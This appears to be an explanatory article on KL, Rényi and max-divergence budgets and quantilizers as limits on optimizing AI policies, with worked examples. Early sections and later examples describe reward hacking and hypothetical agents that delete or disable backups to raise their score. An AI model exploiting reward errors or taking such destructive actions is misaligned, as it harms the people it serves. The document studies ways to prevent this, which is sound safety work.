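# KL, Rényi and max-divergence as limits on how far an AI system may optimize

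## Three ways to measure how far a policy departs from a trusted one

A divergence is a number that expresses how much one probability distribution differs from another. Designers of AI systems use divergences to limit optimization. They start from a trusted distribution over actions or outputs, called the base distribution Q, and let the system improve on it according to some score. The resulting distribution is the system's policy, P, and the designers keep its divergence from Q small. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the departure of P from Q by an average over outcomes, and max-divergence measures it by the single worst outcome. The Rényi divergences form a family that runs from KL divergence to max-divergence.

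Optimization needs a limit because the score being optimized is imperfect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the most familiar case, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to turn a language model that only predicts text into an assistant. Developers collect human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model to earn a high reward. Because data are limited and annotators have biases, the reward is always somewhat wrong, and strong optimization tends to exploit the errors. The paper cites an agent in a racing video game that scored highly without completing the course.

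The common remedy is to keep the system close to a trusted distribution. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the idea in its title. The system may pursue its score, but only in ways that the trusted policy might plausibly have chosen. The hope is that outcomes very unlikely under the trusted policy Q will remain very unlikely under the system's policy P. In practice, developers usually subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, and often adjust the multiple during training to hold the divergence near a target. This target serves as a budget k, the largest divergence they allow.

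There is some evidence that the KL penalty helps, and that it helps because the reward model's scores are flawed. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares training with and without the penalty. The policy trained with the penalty performed much better when the reward model was an ordinary one, which may overrate unfamiliar answers, but worse when the reward model was built to err on the low side.

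Other recent work limits probability ratios instead of an average. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several generative models so that the chance of an output in any given set is at most R times its average chance under the models safest for that set. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) describes a filter that accepts a language model's answer only if the answer is not too much more probable under that model than under a guide model trained on permitted topics alone. (The filter adjusts for the length of the answer.)

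### The log-ratio

All of these limits constrain the same quantity. Let x be an outcome, which may be one action, one complete answer or a whole history of actions. Its log-ratio is

ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The log-ratio is zero if x is equally likely under both distributions, positive if optimization has made x more likely, and negative if it has made x less likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a log-ratio of 3 means x is about 20 times as likely as before. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, which is about 0.693 nats.

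The log-ratio is a random variable because the system draws its outcome at random. Privacy researchers call it the privacy loss. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) interprets its value as a measure of how well an observer can tell from the outcome which of two sources produced it.

KL divergence is the mean of the log-ratio when outcomes come from P:

KL(P||Q) = E_P[ ln(P/Q) ] = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

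Cohen and colleagues interpret KL divergence as expected evidence. Suppose the policy produces a series of actions, and an observer wonders whether the policy or the base produced them. KL divergence is the amount of evidence for the policy that the observer should expect to receive.

Max-divergence is the largest value that the log-ratio takes:

D_∞(P||Q) = max over x of ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

A budget of k on max-divergence means that no outcome is more than e^k times as likely under P as under Q. The same limit holds for any set of outcomes, because the set's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, and each of those is at most e^k times its value under Q. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves that max-divergence equals the logarithm of the largest ratio P(A)/Q(A) over all events A.

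The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(P||Q) = (1/(α−1)) · ln E_Q[ (P/Q)^α ].

This is also a summary of the log-ratio, though less obviously than the other two. One of the α factors of P/Q converts the average over Q into an average over P, so the formula becomes (1/(α−1)) · ln E_P[ e^((α−1)·log-ratio) ]. We multiply the log-ratio by α−1, raise e to that power, average, then take the logarithm and divide by α−1 to return to nats. The exponential gives large log-ratios far more weight than a plain average would, and this extra weight grows with the order α. As α goes to infinity, only the largest log-ratio counts, and the result is max-divergence.

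As α falls to 1, the extra weight disappears and the Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence, unless it is infinite for every α above 1. Van Erven and Harremoës give an example in which P has density e^(−2|x|) and Q is the standard normal distribution. KL(P||Q) is only about 0.17 nats, but the Rényi divergence of every order above 1 is infinite because P has much fatter tails than Q. A modest KL divergence therefore does not guarantee that any of the stricter measures is finite.

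Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) gives a short proof. For two orders 1 < α < β, let t = (α−1)/(β−1), which lies between 0 and 1. The function y^t is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the mean of y^t is at most (mean of y)^t. Setting y = (P/Q)^(β−1), averaging over P, taking logarithms and dividing by α−1 gives D_α ≤ D_β. A policy within a ratio cap of k nats is therefore also within a KL budget of k nats and a Rényi budget of k nats at every order in between, but a policy within the KL budget can exceed the ratio cap. Because budgets of the same size are not equally strict, a comparison of KL with max-divergence means little without the size of each budget.

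The three limits also differ in how they restrict the tail of the log-ratio, meaning how often the system produces an outcome much more likely under P than under Q. A ratio cap rules out log-ratios above k altogether. With a Rényi budget, the chance under P that the log-ratio exceeds k by t or more is at most e^(−(α−1)t), by Markov's inequality applied to the exponential average. A KL budget limits the mean log-ratio, which can stay small even when a few values are very large.

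### An example with four outcomes

Suppose a company uses an AI system to look after a server and asks it to free some disk space. The system can clear temporary files, compress old logs, ask the staff which files they need, or delete the backups. Deleting the backups is harmful, and its base rate (its probability under the base distribution Q) is 0.001. The system is scored only on the space it frees, so training shifts probability away from asking and towards the more drastic options. We call the resulting policy A.

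| Outcome | Q | P | P/Q | Log-ratio | P × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear temporary files | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Compress old logs | 0.300 | 0.350 | 1.17 | 0.15 | 0.054 |
| Ask the staff | 0.199 | 0.130 | 0.65 | −0.43 | −0.055 |
| Delete the backups | 0.001 | 0.020 | 20.00 | 3.00 | 0.060 |

The last column sums to the KL divergence, which is small at 0.059 nats. The max-divergence is 3.00 nats, the log-ratio of the harmful outcome, deleting the backups. That outcome has become 20 times as likely, but it still happens in only one run in fifty, so its log-ratio has a weight of 0.02 in the KL divergence.

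For comparison, let policy B clear temporary files with probability 0.62, compress logs with probability 0.30, ask the staff with probability 0.079, and delete the backups with the same probability as the base, 0.001.

| Divergence from Q (nats) | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| KL (order 1) | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Rényi, order 4 | 1.69 | 0.13 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 2.56 | 0.17 |
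| Max-divergence | 3.00 | 0.22 |

Policy B is very slightly further from the base than policy A by KL divergence, but policy A is further by every other measure in the table, and about fourteen times as far by max-divergence. A designer with a KL budget of 0.06 nats would accept policy A and narrowly reject policy B, even though only policy A destroys backups.

These measures apply even if the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes are harmful. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that grouping outcomes together, or passing them through any further process that treats both distributions alike, never raises a divergence of any order (the data processing inequality). Merging the three harmless outcomes of policy A into one lowers the KL divergence from 0.059 to 0.041 nats and leaves the max-divergence at 3.00. A limit on how far the system's outputs diverge from the trusted policy's therefore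 also limits how far their consequences diverge, provided the rest of the world responds to a given output in the same way whichever distribution it came from.

### Why the policy comes first

None of the three measures is symmetric, except that the Rényi divergence of order 1/2 gives the same value in both directions. In KL(P||Q), P is the policy, so the average is taken over what the optimized system does. If the system does something that has probability zero under the base, the divergence is infinite at every order from 1 upwards, and if it does something very rare under the base, the log-ratio is large. Cohen and colleagues cite this as KL divergence's safety advantage over ordinary distances between probabilities, which can stay small when an action goes from nearly impossible to merely improbable.

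Removing behaviour produces little divergence by comparison. Suppose the policy only does things in some set A, and keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the base. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the divergence is then −ln Q(A) at every order, where Q(A) is the probability that the base does something in A. If the base deletes backups with probability 0.001, a server system that never deletes them but otherwise behaves like the base departs from it by about 0.001 nats. A policy that drops half of the base's behaviour, by probability, departs from it by only 0.69 nats.

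Reversing the arguments would undo this. KL(Q||P) averages over what the base does, so it becomes infinite if the policy completely stops doing anything the base does, even deleting backups. For policy A it equals 0.035 nats, and the harmful outcome contributes −0.003 to that sum, so the twentyfold rise in deletions makes the policy look slightly closer to the base. This makes the reversed divergence unsuitable as a limit on new harm.

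### The same limit in privacy research

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about people without exposing any one of them. The publisher adds randomness to the analysis so that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number the publisher chooses. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced the definition in 2006 in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. Their version replaces one record instead of removing it, and requires the absolute log-ratio of the two probabilities to be at most ε for every possible output. *Differential privacy* (Dwork, 2022) states the definition as a bound on max-divergence. This requirement is now called pure differential privacy to distinguish it from later relaxations. The US Census Bureau adopted one of those relaxations,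 Bun and Steinke's version based on Rényi divergence, for the 2020 census.

Privacy and AI safety can use the same mathematics because a divergence depends only on two distributions, not on where they came from. In privacy, P is the distribution of published results with a certain person's record in the data, and Q is the distribution without it. In AI safety, P is the optimized policy and Q is the base policy. Mironov describes the privacy guarantee in terms that apply directly to policies. For any set of outputs labeled bad, the probability of a bad output changes by at most a factor of e^ε. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) shows that almost any useful divergence can be computed from the log-ratio, so two decades of theorems about privacy loss also apply to policies.

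A privacy guarantee must hold for every pair of datasets that differ in one record, and in both directions, because an output that becomes much less likely can also reveal information about a person. By contrast, a limit on an AI system compares one policy with one base for each prompt, and usually only increases in probability matter. A privacy engineer also chooses the noise and can prove the cap, whereas a trained policy comes with no such proof. A ratio limit is workable for language models because, as Kalai and colleagues note, one can compute the probability of any given output by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens (the word fragments from which the model builds text).

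Dwork and colleagues deliberately chose a worst-case measure. Their example is a publisher who picks one of n people at random and releases that person's record. Changing one record alters the distribution of outputs by only 1/n in total variation, a standard distance that adds up differences in probability, yet every release exposes somebody. This rules out total variation, but it is no argument against KL divergence, which is infinite here because the exposed record could not have appeared had the person's data been different. The choice between KL divergence and a ratio cap matters for outcomes that are rare but possible under Q.

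### Where the three limits part

The three measures differ most obviously in how they limit rare, extreme harm. Under a max-divergence limit, the factor by which a disaster can become more likely depends only on the limit, while under a KL or Rényi limit it also depends on the disaster's probability under the trusted policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a quantity, such as the severity of harm, is heavy-tailed under the trusted policy, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, then some policy raises its average arbitrarily high while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

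A deployed model answers many prompts, and an agent may take thousands of steps on one task. The log-ratios of successive steps add up, so a tight limit on each answer or step can still allow a large total departure from the trusted policy over a year of use. How large depends on whether one measures the mean, the tail or the maximum of the sum.

Limiting divergence can also reduce performance, because a divergence does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. If the base policy produces a correct proof of some theorem once in a thousand attempts, a policy that produces it nine times in ten has a max-divergence of at least 6.8 nats, and the same bound would apply if the outcome were a disaster. The dispute is over which limit sacrifices the least performance for a given amount of protection.

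All three measures take the base policy Q as given. If the base often does harm, a policy that stays very close to it can do harm just as often. The base is commonly a model trained to imitate people, and Cohen and colleagues argue that a good imitator in an unfamiliar situation must give some real probability to acts that those people would never commit. A stricter divergence protects against such acts only as far as the base can be trusted. Otherwise, it just holds the system closer to a flawed standard.

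## The case for a KL budget

Of the three measures, KL divergence is the one developers use in training. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that every leading language model was a reinforcement learner with a KL penalty for departing from a model that only predicts text. The penalty is practical because the optimal policy under it has a one-line formula, and a training run can estimate the penalty from the answers it samples. Although KL divergence is an average, it protects against rare harm more than an average would seem to, especially when the reward is bounded.

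### The exponential tilt

Suppose each outcome x has a reward r(x), and the designer wants the policy P that maximizes

E_P[r] − β · KL(P||Q),

where β is a positive number, the weight of the penalty. The solution multiplies each base probability by e^(r(x)/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

P*(x) = Q(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = E_Q[e^(r/β)].

This policy is the exponential tilt of Q. To see that no policy beats it, take any other policy P. The definition of P* gives

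ln(P/P*) = ln(P/Q) − r/β + ln Z.

Now average both sides over P, multiply by β and rearrange:

E_P[r] − β · KL(P||Q) = β · ln Z − β · KL(P||P*).

The left side is the designer's objective. On the right, β · ln Z is the same for every policy, and KL(P||P*) is zero when P = P* and positive otherwise. The tilt P* is therefore the unique optimum, and any other policy P scores lower by exactly β · KL(P||P*).

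Suppose the server system from the earlier example, which has to free disk space, earns a reward of 0 for asking the staff, 0.3 for clearing temporary files, 0.5 for compressing logs and 1 for deleting the backups.

| Outcome | Reward | Q | Tilt, β = 0.5 | Tilt, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear temporary files | 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.471 | 0.131 |
| Compress old logs | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.422 | 0.580 |
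| Ask the staff | 0 | 0.199 | 0.103 | 0.003 |
| Delete the backups | 1 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.287 |
| KL from Q (nats) | | 0 | 0.053 | 1.82 |

The system deletes the backups in about four runs in a thousand with the heavier penalty and in more than a quarter of runs with the lighter one. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward.

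The tilt also has the highest expected reward of any policy with the same or less KL divergence, because a policy that beat it would score higher on the objective, which the tilt maximizes. A designer with a budget of k nats can therefore adjust β until the tilt's divergence equals k, which reduces the choice among all distributions over possible answers to a search for one number. Kim and Sreenath (2026) chose KL for this reason in a different problem in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*. They train controllers to cope with simulator errors by giving more weight to the simulated environments in which the controller does badly, and a KL budget keeps those weights near their starting values.

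The formula can't be applied directly to a language model because Z is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. Training avoids Z because the objective is an average over the policy's own answers, E_P[r − β · ln(P/Q)]. The developer samples an answer, scores it, subtracts β times its log-ratio, and adjusts the policy towards answers with a high total. The maximum log-ratio is much harder to train on, because a few thousand sampled answers give a fair estimate of the mean but can easily miss the answer with the largest value. The KL penalty also changes smoothly with the policy, so it guides every training step, whereas a cap on the log-ratio has no effect until an answer reaches it.

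### KL in reinforcement learning from human feedback

In the standard recipe, described in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the base distribution Q, called the reference model, is usually a frozen copy of the model after fine-tuning on human demonstrations. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores whose differences predict which answer people prefer. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these differences, so the predicted preferences stay the same. The tilt doesn't change either, because the constant cancels against Z.

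To apply the penalty, the training code subtracts, at each token, β times the difference between the token's log probability under the policy and under the base. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that the reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of the answer, while the penalty is spread over all of its tokens. The two main algorithms are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and the simpler Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). According to *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026), PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, and GRPO adds a KL term at the end of its objective.

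Developers want the policy to stay near the base model because the reward model learned from answers like the base model's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that without the KL penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023, which Cohen and colleagues describe, support a KL budget. Gao and colleagues built a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that nearly agreed with it on the base model's outputs, optimized the proxy, and used KL divergence to measure how far the optimization had gone. As the divergence grew, the real reward rose at first and then fell. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists among PPO's limitations that even with the penalty, a policy may exploit the weaknesses of a misspecified reward model.

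The KL term also stabilizes training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports experiments in which GRPO had a KL penalty weight of 0.04 and a sparse reward that came only at the end. Without the penalty, the error rose during training instead of falling. But the penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest batch of answers, not from a fixed base.

*Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (Deshmukh, Chittepu and colleagues, 2026) explains why algorithms limit individual updates. An algorithm estimates how good a new policy would be from data that the current policy produced, and the estimate is reliable only if the two policies are close. Trust Region Policy Optimization therefore limits the KL divergence of each update, and PPO clips the probability ratio instead. These limits are measured from the current policy, which changes with every update, so they make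 each update more reliable without limiting the total distance from Q. Limiting optimization as a whole requires measuring from a fixed base.

KL is also harder to control with a fixed penalty weight than with a budget. Cohen and colleagues could not find a weight that worked for their language-model agent. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a weight heavy enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. So they built a policy network that takes the budget as an input and cannot exceed it, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats for a whole episode.

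### A limit on every harmful event

An average seems a weak defence against a single harmful event, but a KL budget does limit the probability of each one. Sort all outcomes into two groups, "harmful" and "not harmful". Let q be the base rate of harm and p its probability under the policy. Merging outcomes never raises the divergence, so a KL budget of k nats implies

p · ln(p/q) + (1−p) · ln((1−p)/(1−q)) ≤ k.

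Expanding the logarithms turns the left side into

[p · ln p + (1−p) · ln(1−p)] + p · ln(1/q) + (1−p) · ln(1/(1−q)).

The bracket is the negative of the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, so it is at least −ln 2. The last term is never negative. Replacing the bracket with −ln 2 and dropping the last term leaves p · ln(1/q) − ln 2 ≤ k, and so

p ≤ (k + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

This is KL's event bound, and it holds for every event at once, including those the designer never thought of. The bound is lower for harms that are rarer under the base, but it falls slowly because it depends on q only through a logarithm. With a budget of 1 nat, it is still 0.12 for a harm with a base rate of one in a million. At q = 0 the bound reaches zero, since taking an action that is impossible under the base would make the KL infinite. This rarely helps with language models, because softmax gives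 every token a positive probability.

The bound is strictest for harm that the system commits every time. If p = 1, the two-outcome divergence is ln(1/q), so the policy can make an event certain only if the event's base rate is at least e^(−k). A ratio cap of k nats imposes the same condition. Under Cohen and colleagues' 10-nat budget, an agent can do something in every episode only if the base does it in at least one episode in about 22,000. KL and max-divergence budgets of the same size therefore differ only on harm that the system commits some of the time.

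The same algebra limits average harm. Let h(x) be the severity of the harm in outcome x and use it in place of the reward in the identity above. Since KL(P||P*) cannot be negative,

E_P[h] ≤ β · KL(P||Q) + β · ln E_Q[e^(h/β)]

for every β > 0, and a designer can pick whichever β gives the lowest figure. Setting h to 1 for harmful outcomes and 0 for the rest, with β = 1/ln(1/q), gives the event bound again. Kwa and colleagues prove a related result: if a quantity is light-tailed under the base, the most that a policy can add to its average shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. For heavy-tailed harm the exponential average is infinite and the inequality is empty.

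### Total variation as an alternative

A total variation budget of δ keeps the probability of every event within δ of its probability under the base policy Q, but it doesn't prevent unrestrained optimization in some runs. For example, a policy can follow Q with probability 1−δ and otherwise hand control to M, a pure reward maximizer. The probability of any event E then changes by δ · |M(E) − Q(E)|, which is at most δ, so the policy stays within the budget however safe Q is and however extreme M is. With δ = 0.01, M controls about one run in a hundred.

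Cohen and colleagues prove that when a policy maximizes expected reward under a total-variation limit, the only actions it makes more likely than the base policy does are those that maximize reward. This is true even if the base imitates the trusted policy perfectly. If the designer worries that reward-maximizing actions are dangerous, optimizing under a total-variation limit makes exactly those actions more likely.

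Such mixtures have a large KL divergence from the base when the maximizer's favourite action is rare enough under the base. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that scores as highly as possible under Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The best sequence they found had a probability of about e^(−1340) under the language model Llama 7B-chat. Consider a policy that copies Llama 99% of the time and produces this sequence otherwise. Its total variation distance from Llama is only 0.01, but its KL divergence is 13.35 nats, and it raises the average reward by less than 0.03. A policy could gain far more reward with the same KL divergence by restricting itself to Llama's better-scoring answers.

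A KL budget gives less protection against actions that the base is more likely to take. Suppose the base takes the maximizer's favourite action with probability q, and a mixture follows the maximizer with a small probability δ and the base otherwise. The mixture's KL divergence from the base is then roughly δ · ln(δ/q) nats. If q is one in a million and δ is one in a thousand, the divergence is only about 0.007 nats, even though the action is a thousand times as likely as under the base.

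### Bounded rewards and the exponential mechanism

Critics of KL rely on cases like this, in which a policy commits a rare harm occasionally at almost no cost. The best reply is that such a policy is not the one that a KL penalty selects. If the reward lies in a bounded range, the exponential tilt obeys a ratio cap. Let every reward lie between m and m + R. Then

e^(r(x)/β) ≤ e^((m+R)/β) for every x, and Z = E_Q[e^(r/β)] ≥ e^(m/β), so

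P*(x)/Q(x) = e^(r(x)/β) / Z ≤ e^(R/β).

For a reward range of 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is e^10, so no outcome or set of outcomes is more than about 22,000 times as likely under the tilt as under the base. The true ratio is often much lower, since it comes near the cap only if the base almost always earns the minimum reward. In the server example with β = 0.1, deleting the backups becomes 287 times as likely. With β = 0.5, the cap is 7.4 and the true ratio is 3.8.

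The cap follows from a theorem in privacy research. McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, wanted to set auction prices without revealing individual bids. Adding random noise to the best price would not work, because a slight change in price can reduce revenue from its maximum to zero. Their solution, the exponential mechanism, chooses a price at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with revenue. Avigad (2008), in slides with the same title, presents the general form, which selects a result x with probability proportional to μ(x) · e^(ε · score(x)), where μ is any base measure. This is the exponential tilt, with μ as the base distribution and ε = 1/β.

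The theorem applies to two score functions that differ by at most Δ on every result. Switching from one to the other multiplies the numerator of any probability by at most e^(εΔ) and shrinks the normalizing constant by at most the same factor, so the probability rises by a factor of at most e^(2εΔ). The ratio cap follows from comparing the reward with a constant reward at the midpoint of its range. The two differ by at most R/2, and tilting Q by a constant leaves it unchanged, so setting ε = 1/β and Δ = R/2 gives a cap of e^(2 · (1/β) · (R/2)), or e^(R/β).

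*KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to language model training. It shows that sampling an answer from the exact KL-penalized optimum protects the privacy of the people whose judgements trained the reward model, with no added noise. This result compares policies trained on two slightly different sets of judgements, whereas the ratio cap compares a policy with its base. The result covers a single sampled answer and assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features.

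The reply depends on how large the range is relative to β. Kwa and colleagues point out that a widely used implementation of reinforcement learning from human feedback leaves rewards unbounded. Developers can clip them, as researchers did with Atari games by limiting each change in score to between −1 and 1, but clipping can create errors of its own. A stock-trading agent with clipped profits has no reason to care about huge gains or losses. Some rewards are bounded by nature, such as 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise, but developers may use very light penalties with them. *Target Policy Optimization* used a weight of 0.001 on a set of school mathematics problems. For the exact optimum of a raw reward with range 1 and a fixed base, that weight would imply a cap of e^1000, which is no limit at all. (GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers, so its weights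 do not translate directly into caps.)

### Exact optimum and trained policy

The cap holds for the exact tilt, which algorithms such as PPO only approximate, and a policy that falls slightly short of the optimum can still break it. Under the rewards above with β = 0.5, the cap is 7.4. Policy A from the previous section has a largest ratio of 20, because it deletes the backups with probability 0.02 against a base rate of 0.001. It still scores 0.316 on the penalized objective, compared with 0.330 for the optimum, and its KL divergence from Q is 0.059 nats, compared with 0.053 for the tilt. A developer watching these two figures during training would therefore see a nearly optimal policy.

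The identity for the tilt explains this. The shortfall in the objective equals β · KL(P||P*), so a small shortfall guarantees only that the policy is close to the tilt on average. To extend their privacy guarantee to an imperfectly trained policy, Zhang and colleagues need the stronger condition that the log-ratio between that policy and the tilt is small for every outcome, in both directions. If the log-ratio is at most c nats in either direction, the ratio cap weakens only to e^(R/β + c). But to establish c, the developer would have to limit the ratio for every outcome, and one of the attractions of KL was avoiding that.

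An imperfectly trained policy still has a limit on its KL divergence if it scores at least as well as the base on the penalized objective. Its divergence is then at most its gain in reward divided by β, which cannot exceed R/β. For a reward range R of 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 10 nats. The event bound then allows a harm with a base rate of one in a million to reach a probability of 0.77, while the exact tilt keeps it below 0.023. A designer who sets a KL budget and accepts any policy within it can rely only on the event bound.

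## The case for limiting every probability ratio

A ratio cap gives the same protection for any policy that satisfies it, however badly training approximated the optimum. It also limits expected harm to a known multiple of the reference policy's expected harm, even if nobody has worked out what the harm might be.

### Outcomes, events and costs

For a budget of k nats, consider three limits on a policy P with base Q:

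- The outcome limit: P(x) ≤ e^k · Q(x) for every outcome x.
- The event limit: P(E) ≤ e^k · Q(E) for every event E.
- The cost limit: E_P[c] ≤ e^k · E_Q[c] for every cost function c that is never negative.

These limits are equivalent. If the outcome limit holds, multiplying both sides by c(x) preserves the inequality because c(x) is not negative, and summing over all outcomes gives the cost limit. If the cost limit holds, it applies to the cost that equals 1 for outcomes in E and 0 for all others. The expectation of this cost is the probability of E, so the event limit holds. Applying the event limit to an event that contains only one outcome gives the outcome limit.

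The equivalence means that a designer who wants the expected value of any cost to grow by at most a factor of 10 must impose a ratio cap of ln 10 nats. If a policy breaks the cap for even one outcome, the expected cost of something that happens only in that outcome will grow by more than a factor of 10. Kurri, Kosut and Sankar (2022), in *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage*, state that max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio E_P[f]/E_Q[f] over all non-negative functions f. Policy A in the server example deletes the backups 20 times as often as the base does, so the expected cost of lost backups grows by a factor of 20. Any cost that also arises from other outcomes grows by less.

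Unlike the KL bound on average harm, the cap's bound covers heavy-tailed harm, as long as the harm has a finite mean under the base. The cap is also much stricter on rare events. With a budget of 1 nat, it keeps an event with a base rate of one in a million below three in a million, while the KL bound on the event's probability is 0.12.

The cap is weaker against harm by omission. Suppose a medical assistant's base model warns of a dangerous drug interaction in 90% of relevant answers. It fails to warn in the other 10%, and a cap of ln 10 lets a policy make that failure up to ten times as likely, so the policy could stop warning altogether.

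### Harm that nobody has named

Like the KL event bound, the event limit covers every event at once, so the designer doesn't need a list of forbidden outcomes. Privacy researchers value the same property. Dwork (2011) describes differential privacy as a promise to each person who contributes data that "you will not be affected, adversely or otherwise", whatever other information exists. Mironov's version groups all the bad outputs into one event, and a person doesn't have to tell the publisher which consequence she fears.

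Textbook examples of privacy often use a small budget such as ε = 0.1, which makes a bad outcome at most 11% more likely. An AI system that performs much better than its base model usually needs a larger budget, and a cap of ln 10 lets a bad outcome become up to ten times as likely.

Mironov also interprets pure differential privacy as a limit on evidence, since no output can shift the odds between two neighbouring datasets by more than a factor of e^ε. For policies, a cap of k nats means that one outcome never gives an observer more than k nats of evidence that the policy, rather than the base, produced it, whereas a KL budget limits only the expected evidence.

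Researchers have used the event limit to address copyright. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) describes a standard called near access-freeness, which compares a generative model with a "safe" model that had no access to a given copyrighted work. The generative model's max-divergence from the safe model must stay within a budget for every prompt and every protected work. This limits how many times more likely the generative model is to copy a work than the safe model. The safe model is very unlikely to write a long passage from a novel it has never seen, so even a large factor leaves the probability small. The limit applies to any definition of copying, so nobody has to choose one before building the model.

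### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, designed an agent that gets the most out of a ratio cap. She called it a quantilizer and published it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer has a base distribution over actions and a utility function U, which estimates how good each action is. It also has a fraction q between 0 and 1. (In this context q is the share of the base that the agent keeps, not a base rate.) A top-q quantilizer chooses its action as follows:

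1. It ranks all actions by estimated utility.
2. It goes down the ranking until the actions it has passed have a combined base probability of q.
3. It samples one of these actions, keeping their relative probabilities the same as under the base.

Each action the agent keeps in full has probability Q(a)/q. If the cutoff falls partway through an action, that action receives the remaining probability, and all other actions have probability zero. The agent imitates the base distribution when q = 1 and approaches a maximizer as q shrinks towards zero.

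A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of actions makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base, so the cost limit applies with a factor of 1/q. For example, according to MIRI's *New paper*, a post announcing Taylor's work, sampling from the top 10% of actions has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base, and sampling from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

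The quantilizer also has the highest expected utility of any policy under the same cap. To prove this, let t be the utility of the lowest-ranked action that the quantilizer keeps. Write P_q for the quantilizer and P for any other policy with P(a) ≤ Q(a)/q for every action. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so subtracting t from every utility doesn't change the difference between the two policies:

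E_{P_q}[U] − E_P[U] = Σ (P_q(a) − P(a)) · (U(a) − t).

If an action's utility is above t, the quantilizer gives it probability Q(a)/q, the most the cap allows, so both brackets are at least zero. If its utility is below t, the quantilizer gives it probability zero, so both brackets are at most zero and their product is at least zero. If its utility is exactly t, the product is zero. The sum is therefore at least zero, so no policy under the cap beats the quantilizer.

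### Ten ways to cut a cloud bill

Suppose a company asks an AI system to reduce its monthly cloud computing bill. The base distribution imitates the company's administrators, and the utility is the estimated saving in thousands of dollars.

| Action | Estimated saving | Base | Top quarter | Top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the nightly backups | 50 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Move the database to an untried provider | 30 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
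| Negotiate a discount | 20 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Reserve capacity a year ahead | 14 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Shut down idle test servers | 12 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Move old files to cheaper storage | 8 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Compress stored files | 6 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete duplicate files | 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove unused accounts | 2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Change nothing | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected saving | | 9.8 | 18.8 | 26.0 |

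The top-tenth quantilizer can't be improved without breaking the cap of 10. Each of its three actions already has ten times its base probability, so any change within the cap would move probability to an action that saves 14 or less.

The estimates may leave out hidden costs, such as the damage if a server fails while the backups are off. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, so its true value is U(a) − c(a), and let B be the expected hidden cost under the base. By the cost limit, the true value of a top-q quantilizer averages at least E[U] − B/q. The next table gives this lower bound for several values of B.

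| Base's expected hidden cost (B) | Base | Top quarter | Top tenth | Always switch off the backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 14.8 | 16.0 | −50 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 6.0 | −150 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 2.8 | −14.0 | −350 |

These are the true averages if the hidden cost comes entirely from switching off the backups. Of the four policies, the top-tenth quantilizer has the best guarantee when the base is safest, the top-quarter quantilizer when B is 2, and imitating the administrators when B is 4.

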